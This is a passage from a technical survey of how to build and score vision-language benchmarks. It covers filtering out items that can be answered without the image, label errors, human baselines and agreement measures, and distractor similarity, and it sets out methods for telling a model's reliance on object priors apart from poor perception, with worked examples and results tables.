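Filtering in B-Clean's way deletes every item that a participating model answered correctly without the images, so such a model will score zero if it ignores the images and repeats its blind answers. That may explain why GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues accept that scores on the filtered set are only relative and do not apply to models left out of the filtering. Because the filter itself lowers the participating models' blind scores, a low blind score from one of them is no evidence that the leak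 has gone. To check for a leak, the designer needs a model that took no part in the filtering.

Deleting items can also reverse a prior instead of removing it. Suppose 100 items ask whether a keyboard or a lamp is nearer, and the keyboard is correct in 80. Blind models that always answer "keyboard" will get those 80 right, so a filter that runs once will delete them and leave 20 items on which the answer is always the lamp. Iterative Bias Pruning is safer because it removes a few items at a time and then retrains the model. Once about 20 of each remained, answering "keyboard" would no longer beat chance, so the method would stop favoring those items for deletion. If it had deleted too many, the retrained model would learn to answer "lamp", which would reveal the new bias. Adding 60 items with the lamp nearer would be better still, since it would balance the answers and keep all 100 originals.

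Faulty items tend to survive these filters. If the answer key is wrong, a model's sensible guess without the image won't match it, so the item will appear to need the image. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have a wrong answer and a filter removes 750 items, none of them faulty. The share of faulty items then rises from 3% to 12%. Yuan and colleagues removed items that models could answer without the image and items that nearly every model got right with it, which left 8,831. Human reviewers, helped by five models, confirmed faults in 1,569 of the remaining items (18%), including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and answers that the scoring program could not match reliably.

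## Checking that the image is enough to settle the answer

A model can fail an item because the item is too hard or because its answer key is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often wrong labels explain failures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to a later human relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels in the validation set were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of the images that every classifier got wrong were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind someone collecting hard images would want.

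Harder distractors carry the same risk, because two options may both be true or be impossible to tell apart by eye. Guo notes that *NaturalBench* discarded about 40% of its candidate pairs because one caption fitted both images. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates from an audit that nearly one in ten POPE questions has a wrong or ambiguous label. One ambiguous case is a dining table under plates. In a sufficiency check, people look for such faults.

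### Collecting independent answers

Several people who did not write the item should answer it separately, without seeing the answer key. They need the same image, question and options as the model, plus the option to say they cannot tell. Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) did much of this in *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, for picture puzzles from primary-school exams in Zambia and India. Three people answered each puzzle and could refuse if they found no correct answer. The team dropped 34 puzzles on which no answer had a majority or at least two people refused. Of the 701 puzzles in the final set, all three people agreed on 658 and two of the three agreed on 43.

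The team kept those 43 because one person's mistake suggested they were harder. But a puzzle with two correct options would look the same. If three people choose between two correct options, at least two must agree, so a majority rule will never remove the puzzle.

Fixing the answer key in advance and requiring people to match it works better. The table shows how often different rules would keep a sound item, which each person answers correctly 90% of the time, and how often they would keep a faulty item, which has two true options that people choose between at random.

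| Answers that must match the key | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 50% |
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 19% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 3% |

Strict rules also discard many sound items and leave a set that is unusually easy for people. It is better to have people mark every option as true, false or impossible to tell, and to keep the item only if they mark the intended answer true and all the others false. Someone who sees both a fork and a spoon beside the plate will mark both options true, so the item will be dropped.

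*GUI-Primitives* (2026), a test of finding things on computer screens, has a simpler version of this step. Five people first judged whether each instruction was unambiguous, then chose between the target and a distractor. The first check removed 11 of 196 items. This method depends on people noticing ambiguity, which they may not do once they have found one good answer.

People can also guess the answer from the general type of scene. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) told its 30 annotators to use only visible evidence and ignore "broad scene priors". A designer can go further and ask each annotator to outline the part of the image that settles the answer.

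### Reading the agreement figures

Two people will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In *Seeing is not Enough*, annotators agreed on 86% of labels. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is 0.72. If 90% of the labels had been the same, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 86% would give a kappa of only 0.22. Designers should therefore report both figures.

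Neither figure is very informative if people don't answer independently. In Singla and colleagues' study, people agreed 98.3% of the time, with a score of 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. But they were judging an answer that a model had proposed, and a plausible answer can lead several people to the same mistake.

Agreement is also different from human accuracy. Huti and colleagues took 94% as the score a model needs to be useful in classrooms, because all three people agreed on that share of the final puzzles. By the same counts, the average person matched the final answers 98% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret because the same people determined the answers. A fair human baseline requires testing new people after the filtering. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 78%, so the choice of baseline hardly affects the conclusion, though it would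 matter for a model near 95%.

### Giving people and models the same view

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 benchmark reports and found that 52 had no human baseline. Only one stated a time limit for its annotators, and only one gave the screen resolution. To find out how much such details matter, the team tested 100 people online on 960 items from ten benchmarks, including What'sUp, SugarCrepe and Winoground, with each item reduced to two options. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and read the question either before or after the image. In the table, kappa measures how well one person agreed with the majority of the others. The last column shows how many of 20 models, tested in March and October 2026, outscored people.

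| Time with the image | Question first shown | Human accuracy | Kappa | Models above people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% | 0.37 | 13 |
| 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7% | 0.39 | 13 |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% | 0.51 | 7 |
| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% | 0.63 | 6 |

Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take the test. The answer options also have to match those the models get. On 192 items, restoring each item's original two to five options lowered human accuracy in that condition from 73.6% to 57.8%.

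Without the image, the models scored between 49% and 60%, where chance is 50%. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 59.6%, about six standard errors above chance, so some items can be guessed at better than chance without the image. With the image, it scored 87.0%, so most of its success depends on something in the image.

Answering correctly may not require seeing much of the image. People who saw it for only 80 milliseconds scored 17 points above chance, though a glimpse that short gives them the gist of a scene and little chance to search it. Cutting Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image input from 1,280 tokens to 16 lowered its accuracy only from 88% to 76%, compared with 54% with no image. Either the important objects were large, or the kind of scene made the answer likely. A designer worried about the second possibility could use a glimpse or a very coarse image as another leak check.

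People can also fail sound items. V\* tests small details in large photographs, and its published human score is 98.95%. In *HumanVQA*, people scored 60.6% on V\* items in the best condition, probably because they could not zoom in and the image was at most 6.7 inches wide. On 18 of the 960 items, all eleven stronger models answered correctly but at most half of the people did, and nine of those items came from V\*. Dropping every item that this group failed would have removed good questions.

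Testing two groups of people can separate the possible causes of a model's failure. One group sees the full-resolution image and can zoom, which tests whether the image contains the evidence. The other sees the image exactly as the model receives it. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks its input to 336 pixels a side, so a fork 40 pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel photograph ends up about three pixels wide. If only the first group can answer, the item is sound, but that model's failure is not evidence that it relied on object priors.

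### Showing only the evidence that should be enough

Reviewers who see every view may answer a question using evidence the designer did not intend. In *SSMNBench*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this for 3,300 four-option questions about people and objects filmed by several cameras. For each question, annotators recorded either a single view or the smallest group of views that was enough to answer it. Reviewers then saw only the question and those views. The team removed or changed every question that the reviewers could not answer confidently.

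Five other people later took the test. The table compares them with two models. The blind scores are from Gemini 2.5 Flash without images.

| Condition | One view is enough | Several views needed |
|---|---|---|
| People, with the recorded views | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| People, with two extra views | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| People, with one needed view removed | – | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with the recorded views | 47.5% | 42.4% |
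| Blind model | 26.9% | 24.6% |

The first and last rows show what a designer wants, since people can nearly always answer with the evidence and a blind model can only guess. In the third row, people were missing a supposedly necessary view but still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, because they could rule out some options and choose the most likely of the rest. They needed the missing view to be certain, but often could make a good guess without it. Testing people with part of the evidence removed is therefore also useful as a leak check.

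For questions about objects, Guo and colleagues chose three distractors: the object nearest to the correct one, the object most similar to it in appearance, and a random object from the scene. A model that picks the nearest object may have located the right area but misidentified what was there, while one that picks the most similar object may have looked in the wrong place. The random object is easier to reject, so the item does not depend entirely on fine differences. However, the correct object is both near one option and similar to another, so a model might find it from those relations without using the question. The other sets whose correct answer is in the middle of its distractors have the same problem.

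### Measuring visual difference before asking people

Human answers are expensive, so it helps to find suspiciously similar objects first. Gupta, Tao and Choi (2026), in *CALIPER*, did this for 18 3D-printed screws, nuts and gears. They used an image-recognition model to turn each cropped picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity. For a crop $r$ of object $A$, let $s_{\text{own}}(r)$ be its highest similarity to any other crop of $A$, and $s_{\text{other}}(r)$ its highest similarity to any crop of object $B$. The margin and the separability index are

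$$m(r)=s_{\text{own}}(r)-s_{\text{other}}(r),\qquad S(A\to B)=\frac{\mu_m}{\sigma_m},$$

where $\mu_m$ is the average margin across all crops of $A$, and $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of those margins.

Suppose a designer has four crops of a dinner fork and is considering a spoon and a dessert fork as distractors. The similarities here are invented.

| Crop of dinner fork | $s_{\text{own}}$ | $s_{\text{other}}$, spoon | Margin, spoon | $s_{\text{other}}$, dessert fork | Margin, dessert fork |
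|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

For the spoon, the mean margin is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.028, so $S=7.1$. For the dessert fork, they are 0.01 and 0.014, so $S=0.7$. The second crop of the dinner fork even looks more like a dessert fork than like any other crop of the dinner fork. The index divides by the standard deviation because, if the margin varies enough, some views can be confusing even when the average margin is large. The index also depends on direction, so the designer should calculate it from $B$ to $A$ too.

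No single index value is safe for every test. In the *CALIPER* tests, every ordered pair with at least 5% confusion had an index below 20, so an index of 7 would not rule out mistakes. The index came from the reference pictures alone, while the test photographs had different poses, lighting and obstructions and allowed more than two answers.

A low index also doesn't show that people would fail. Two of the screws had an index near zero, although one was about 1.4 times the size of the other. The system had resized every crop to the same dimensions, which removed the difference. When Gupta and colleagues added size measurements from a depth camera, accuracy on those two screws rose from 37.9% to 75.3%. An embedding can also lose details that remain visible in the picture. VisRes chose its hardest patches by their similarity in DINOv2, the model *CALIPER* also builds on, and people still scored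 94.1%. A low index is a good reason to send a pair to human reviewers, but not to reject it.

### When two answers remain possible

Some questions cannot be answered from an image, however closely it is examined. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corridor that could be behind an open doorway, reflected in a mirror or shown on a screen. All three can produce the same image, but the nearest physical surface is different in each, so the image does not show whether the wall has an opening.

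Their system considers how the view would change if the camera moved. Let $\Delta_{ij}(a)$ be the difference between the views that explanations $i$ and $j$ predict after movement $a$. The system abstains if

$$\min_{(i,j)}\ \max_a\ \Delta_{ij}(a)<\epsilon,$$

where the minimum covers every pair of explanations still in contention and $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference that counts. Suppose the best available movement separates doorway from mirror by 6 pixels and doorway from screen by 4, but mirror from screen by only 0.3. With a threshold of 1 pixel, the system abstains if mirror and screen are both still possible.

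On computer-generated scenes that no permitted movement could resolve, one version of the system answered confidently 76.4% of the time with abstention disabled and never with it enabled. With the better of two ways to choose a movement, the abstaining system still answered 61.0% of all scenes, always correctly, and abstained on only 3.0% of those it could have resolved. Raising the limit on sideways movement from 30 cm to 1 m increased the share of resolvable scenes from 62.8% to 72.8%.

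A model given one photograph cannot view the scene from another angle. If two explanations fit the photograph and lead to different options, the designer should add another view or make "cannot tell" the correct answer. Pairing each "cannot tell" item with a solvable version keeps a model from succeeding by always abstaining. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of physics videos in which one change makes the outcome impossible to determine. The best of 16 models scored 0.292 on a measure that requires both correct answers and correct abstentions. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), models still answered 30% to 71% of questions after researchers removed the evidence needed to answer them.

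Human agreement does little to prevent this problem. Five people might all call the corridor a doorway because doorways are more common than mirrors that large, and their kappa would be high. To catch such cases, someone has to try to describe a different scene that would produce the same image. Karim and colleagues' method has the same limit, since it compares only the explanations on its list. An extra test for unlisted explanations detected only 4.2% of water-like surfaces, mostly because a mirror fitted the view well enough.

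### Close enough to be hard, far enough to be fair

To decide how similar distractors should be, a designer can sort candidates into bands by similarity and test people on a sample from each. If people score 98% with the least similar band, 96% with the middle band and 75% with the most similar, the middle band is the best choice. A band with a good average can still contain faulty items, so each item needs its own check.

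Cropping and resizing can change whether an image contains enough information to settle the answer. A close crop makes small parts easier to see, but it may remove the plate that shows how large a fork is. The designer therefore has to repeat the human check on the final images. A simpler control question can also help show whether models fail because they can't make out the objects. The models tested on Common-O recognised nearly every object in single images, so poor visibility was unlikely to explain their failures across two scenes.

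Lower resolution does not always matter. In Guo and colleagues' table, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2.7 points to extra views at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 2.3 at 640 × 480. These results do not support their claim that reducing resolution makes models much easier to distract with extra views. With only the recorded views, the model scored one or two points lower on the smaller images. People scored over 90% on these questions, so most of the model's errors must have a cause other than low resolution.

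Model answers can help select items for people to recheck. Yuan and colleagues flagged items where most models gave the same answer but it differed from the key, and items where the models' answers were nearly tied. In a set designed to oppose object priors, however, a shared prior would lead models to the same wrong answer. Reviewers should therefore see the flagged items mixed with others, without knowing which ones the models failed, because otherwise they may delete the items that work best.

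## Scoring so that reliance on priors can be told from poor sight

Once people have confirmed that an image settles the answer, a wrong answer is the model's mistake, but it could have several causes. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with five legs and a model answers "four". The model may have given the usual number without counting, or counted and missed a leg. It may also have detected five legs but answered "four" because five is so unusual. Designers can't identify the cause from one wrong answer, so they have to compare answers to related items.

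### Splitting accuracy by the usual answer

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of yes/no items. Each pair asks the same question about two images, and the usual answer is right for one image and wrong for the other. Model A reads the images correctly in 60 pairs and gives the usual answer to both items in the other 40. Model B also reads the images correctly in 60 pairs but guesses at random in the other 40. The table shows their expected scores.

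| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on prior-consistent items | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy on prior-conflicting items | 60% | 80% |
| Pair accuracy | 60% | 70% |

Splitting accuracy by item type distinguishes reliance on priors from poor sight, which average accuracy does not. Model B has the higher pair accuracy, although both models read the same number of pairs, because it guesses on 40 pairs and gets both answers right by luck in a quarter of them. Chance pair accuracy is 25% for yes/no items and $1/k^2$ for items with $k$ options. In a design like NaturalBench's, which crosses two images with two questions, a guesser gets all four answers right one time in 16.

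The two accuracies can also be used to estimate how often a model reads the image and what it does otherwise. Let $s$ be the share of pairs it reads and $u$ the chance that it gives the usual answer when it does not. Then

$$A_{\text{consistent}}=s+(1-s)u,\qquad A_{\text{conflicting}}=s+(1-s)(1-u),$$

and adding the two gives

$$s=A_{\text{consistent}}+A_{\text{conflicting}}-1.$$

Both models have $s=0.6$, but $u$ is 1 for Model A and 0.5 for Model B.

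This calculation assumes that the model reads both images in a pair equally well. Suppose a model with no prior reads 80% of the ordinary images but only 40% of the unusual ones, and guesses on the rest. It would score 90% and 70%, and the formulas would give $u=0.75$, which looks like a moderate prior. So a gap between the two accuracies is evidence of a prior only if the unusual images are as easy to see as the ordinary ones.

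Another measure is the share of errors that match the usual answer. It is useless on prior-conflicting yes/no items, where the usual answer is the only possible error. If these items had four options, Model B's 40 guesses would produce about 10 correct answers, 10 usual ones and 20 others. About a third of its errors would then match the usual answer, compared with all of Model A's. This makes it striking that Alzahrani and colleagues found that 77% of miscounts of parts matched the usual answer.

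In PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues report the prior-following error rate, the share of all answers that match the usual one. They count evasive or unclear answers separately as "other". GPT-5 gave the usual answer to about half of the counterfactual items but an "other" answer to only 2.0%. The team takes this imbalance as a sign that the errors come from priors. Part of the imbalance comes from the format, since the benchmark includes yes/no questions.

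The "other" category is still useful for detecting when a model follows the prior less often without answering more accurately. When InternVL3.5-38B received a crop of the altered area, its prior-following rate fell by 2.8 points, but its accuracy also fell and its "other" answers rose by 8.5 points.

### Comparing each answer with the model's own guess

Test designers usually decide which answer counts as the expected one, but a model may expect a different one. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that six models agreed with one another on the expected answer less than 80% of the time. For their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, they therefore record each model's answer without the image and treat it as that model's prior. The benchmark has 4,500 four-option items about rare but possible scenes, such as a square watermelon.

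The team drops any item the model gets right without the image. The prior adherence rate is the share of the remaining items on which the model gives the same answer with the image as without it. The table gives results from October 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct | Repeats its blind answer | Share of errors that repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% | 87% |
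| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% | 89% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 63.0% | 30.0% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.3% | 42.7% | 88% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 21.5% | 72.1% | 92% |

If errors were random, about a third would repeat the model's blind answer, the one it gives without the image. The share of errors that do is nearly as high for the strongest model as for a tiny one that scores below 25%. A model that can't make out the image has little except its blind answer to go on, so it will repeat that answer too. The measure therefore shows that models fall back on their blind answers, but not whether they do so because they can't make out the image.

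Ma and colleagues also conclude that larger models do not resist their priors better, but their overall figures suggest otherwise. The adherence rate falls from 63.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 37.0% for the largest, and from 51.5% to 30.0% for InternVL3.5. The conclusion may hold for some of the benchmark's six categories, but it does not hold for all six combined.

For open models, the team can also measure how far the image changes the model's confidence in the correct answer. Let $p_B$ be the probability the model gives that answer without the image and $p_V$ the probability with it. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the visual information gain is

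$$\text{VIG}=\ln\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}-\ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}.$$

If the probability of the correct answer rises from 1% to 30%, the gain is 3.7, although the model will probably still answer wrongly. A gain near zero means the image made almost no difference. The gain therefore separates a model that got some evidence from the image, but not enough to change its answer, from one that got none.

### Testing each ability in turn

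A more direct approach is to test for the other possible causes of failure before testing for reliance on the prior. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does this in four stages. One example uses a generated picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword instead of a torch.

| Stage | What the model receives | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An ordinary picture and an instruction to use common sense | The statue holds a torch | The statue holds a sword |
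| Perception | The altered picture | The Statue of Liberty is there | An umbrella is there |
| Commonsense bias | The altered picture and a sentence describing the sword | The statue holds a sword | The statue holds a torch |
| Language prior | The altered picture alone | The statue holds a sword | The statue holds a torch |

To pass a stage, a model has to judge both statements correctly, so a model that guesses at random passes 25% of the time and one that always answers "true" never passes. The final score covers only the cases where the model passed the other three stages.

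The third stage tests whether a model avoids stating something odd. The text gives the model the answer, so if it still rejects the sword, poor sight is not the cause. The model may be avoiding an answer that contradicts common sense, or it may be unable to follow the instruction to ignore common sense.

The table shows results from 2024. The last column gives the pass rate on the final test over all cases, whatever happened in the earlier stages.

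| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Commonsense bias | Language prior | Language prior, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4V | 90.1% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 94.4% | 95.7% | 76.1% | 58.6% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.9% | 92.1% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 58.6% | 73.5% | 28.2% | 14.6% | 21.0% |

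The last two models have almost the same score over all cases, but very different scores once the earlier stages have removed other causes of failure. This is still a good reason to test in stages, although the scores are too old to show how current models behave. GPT-4o was already close to 90% in 2024, so the set also leaves little room to tell stronger models apart.

Even for the older models, the final scores are hard to compare because each model is scored on a different set of cases. LLaVA-1.5-13B reached the last stage on at most a quarter of cases, and GPT-4o on up to 90%. The scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4V's final score from 77.6% to 87.1% but lowered OmniLMM's from 81.4% to 50.8%.

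A more basic weakness is that the perception stage confirms that the model can recognise the statue, but not that it can see the sword. A model that couldn't make out the object in the statue's hand would pass this stage, answer as if it were a torch, and fail the last stage. The benchmark would then misclassify poor sight as reliance on a language prior.

A better control tests the exact detail in question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact and keeps an item only if the model names the visible colour when asked about the picture and the usual colour when asked about the object in general. For a blue strawberry, this shows that the model can identify the blue and also associates strawberries with red. The remaining items are good for studying how a model chooses between the two colours, but they can't be used to measure how often it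 gives the usual colour when asked about the picture, because the selection removes every item where it did.

For the five-legged dog, a designer could cover everything except the legs and ask how many there are. If the model answers "five" for the legs alone and "four" for the whole dog, poor sight is unlikely to explain the error.

Another method is to randomly sample several of a model's answers to the same question. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) did this with three models. Going from one attempt to eight raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 percentage points and lowered the chance that every attempt gave the usual answer by 14 to 18 points. The paper concludes that the models had detected the visual evidence but their priors suppressed it.

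That conclusion needs a control, because more attempts also give random guessing more chances to be right. A model that guesses at random on a yes/no question will be right at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time. The designer could ask the same question about the ordinary image. If the model gives the unusual answer just as often for that image, the extra correct answers came from randomness.

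### Covering the evidence or its usual companions

Medical images offer another way to tell reliance on priors from poor sight, because experts have often marked the area that shows each finding. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of chest X-rays with marked areas to test models that write radiology reports. It covers part of an X-ray and checks which findings the model still reports.

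Suppose an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, which often occur together. If the designer covers the fluid and the model still reports it, the model has taken what Ruffini and colleagues call a direct shortcut. If the designer covers the heart and the model stops reporting the visible fluid, it has taken a contextual shortcut. The contextual shortcut is closer to reliance on an object prior, because the model needed to see the enlarged heart to report fluid that was visible anyway.

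Among the eight models tested in June 2026, the amount of shortcut behaviour varied widely by model and collection. The models that wrote the best reports did not always rely most on the right areas.

Covering the fluid with a black box does not show that it is absent, so a doctor who sees an enlarged heart might still suspect it. The box could also affect the model's answer in ways unrelated to what it hides. A designer can check this by covering an area of the same size that contains no finding.

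A model may change its answer without following the evidence. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced each X-ray with another patient's. In one version the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. Among the questions a model had originally answered correctly, they subtracted the share of answers that changed in the first version from the share that changed in the second. Like the formula for $s$, this score equals the sum of two accuracies minus one, so it is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

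| Model | Answers changed, same correct answer | Answers changed, opposite correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 points |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. On a test that counted only changed answers, it would have appeared to use the image.

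### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers have also looked for signs of reliance on priors inside the model. *Mirage Probes* trains simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model's answer would be labelled "mirage-like" from the model's internal activity while it has the image. To prevent the probes from inferring the label from the topic, the researchers paired two wordings of a question about the same image, one that led to a mirage-like answer and one that did not.

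On questions from three benchmarks, probes of the models' internal activity were right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Guessing would give 50%, and a classifier given only the words of the answers scored 64.9% and 52.2%, respectively. The internal activity therefore seems to contain some information that the wording does not, but not enough to judge individual answers reliably.

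Other probes compared the model's activity with and without the image. On the VQA-RAD medical questions, these probes were right between 88% and 98% of the time, depending on the model, the set of examples and the part of the model they read. That result is less impressive than it looks because the labels also came from comparing the model's responses with and without the image, so the probes had access to much of the information that defined the labels.

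The study is limited mainly by its labels. An answer counts as mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, even if it used the image to confirm a guess. An answer counts as not mirage-like if the model's reply without the image expresses uncertainty or states that an image is needed. The researchers tried two other ways of labelling and rejected them partly because the probes did worse. For Ovis, the matched set had only 164 examples.

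The researchers hypothesize that some mirage-like answers come from clues in the text and others from false visual content that the model generates internally. They have not tested whether changing the activity their probes detect would change the answers.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) sorts errors on yes/no questions into three groups. If the wrong answer is one the model overuses, such as "yes", the error counts as "prior override". Otherwise, it counts as "encoded but disconnected" if the middle layers held the correct answer, and as "perception failure" if they did not. But if a model detects nothing in the image and answers "yes" by default, that error also counts as prior override, so the group can include errors caused by poor sight. A designer could avoid this by checking the middle layers for prior override errors too.

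### When the usual answer is a sound guess

All these measures count the usual answer as an error whenever it is wrong, but a careful reasoner would sometimes give it too. Looking rarely settles a question completely, and when the view is poor, it makes sense to consider what is likely. Bayes' rule gives the right balance:

$$\frac{P(\text{present}\mid E)}{P(\text{absent}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{present})}{P(E\mid\text{absent})},$$

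where $E$ is what the viewer can make out.

Suppose nine in ten kitchens like the one in the photograph have a fork beside the plate, so the prior odds are 9:1 in favour. The picture is blurred, and what is visible is five times as likely if there is no fork. The odds become $9\times\frac{1}{5}=1.8$, or a 64% chance of a fork. "Yes" is still the best answer, even if it turns out to be wrong. If the picture is sharp and the evidence against the fork is 100:1, the odds fall to 0.09, or about an 8% chance, and the prior no longer justifies answering "yes".

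Priors also help models in ordinary use, so suppressing them can make a model much less accurate. Ma and colleagues tested a training method that penalises answers the model would give without the image. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's prior adherence rate from 42.7% to 32.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real photographs, from 71.5% to 53.1%. Their own method, which trains the model on sentences about rare but real cases, lowered the adherence rate to 35.1% and left RealWorldQA accuracy almost unchanged.

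An item therefore shows a fault only when its image is clear enough for the evidence in it to outweigh any reasonable prior. Human accuracy is a rough measure of this clarity. If people are right with probability $h$ both when the object is present and when it is absent, one person's "no" is evidence of $h/(1-h)$ to 1 against its presence. At 90% accuracy that is 9:1, which only balances the prior in the kitchen example. At 98% it is 49:1, which outweighs that prior but not one of 99:1, so items that oppose stronger priors need clearer images.

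A wrong answer about a clear image does not show whether the model sees poorly or relies too much on its prior. A model with weak vision may extract only 5:1 evidence from a sharp photograph and may still weigh that evidence correctly, in which case the fault is in its sight. If the model can report the detail in a control question but still gives the usual answer, it is relying too much on the prior.

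Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, show how much clarity affects the results. They used software to replace polyps, tumours and other lesions with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. A model's score was the share of erased images on which it denied the finding or declined to decide, minus the same share for control images. A model that responded only to signs of editing would score zero. The table shows November 2026 results for four of the nine commercial models tested.

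| Model | Correct on images with the lesion | Still reported the erased lesion | Difference between erased and control images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 47.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 34.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 30.6 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 26.9 points |

None of the nine models reported a finding when the image was plain grey, so the question alone did not cause these errors. The errors could have come from the surrounding tissue or from traces of the lesion left after editing.

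To check for such traces, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited. They still saw the finding in 16 of them, so the models' 64.6% reporting rate on those images is weak evidence of a fault. The rate was 43.3% on the 20 images that the specialists accepted, and 37.8% (95% interval 23.7% to 53.3%) on the 15 where the specialist gave a definite "no". The average over all 219 erased images was about 53%, so unclear images probably inflated the apparent error rate, but the models still often reported lesions that a specialist could not see.
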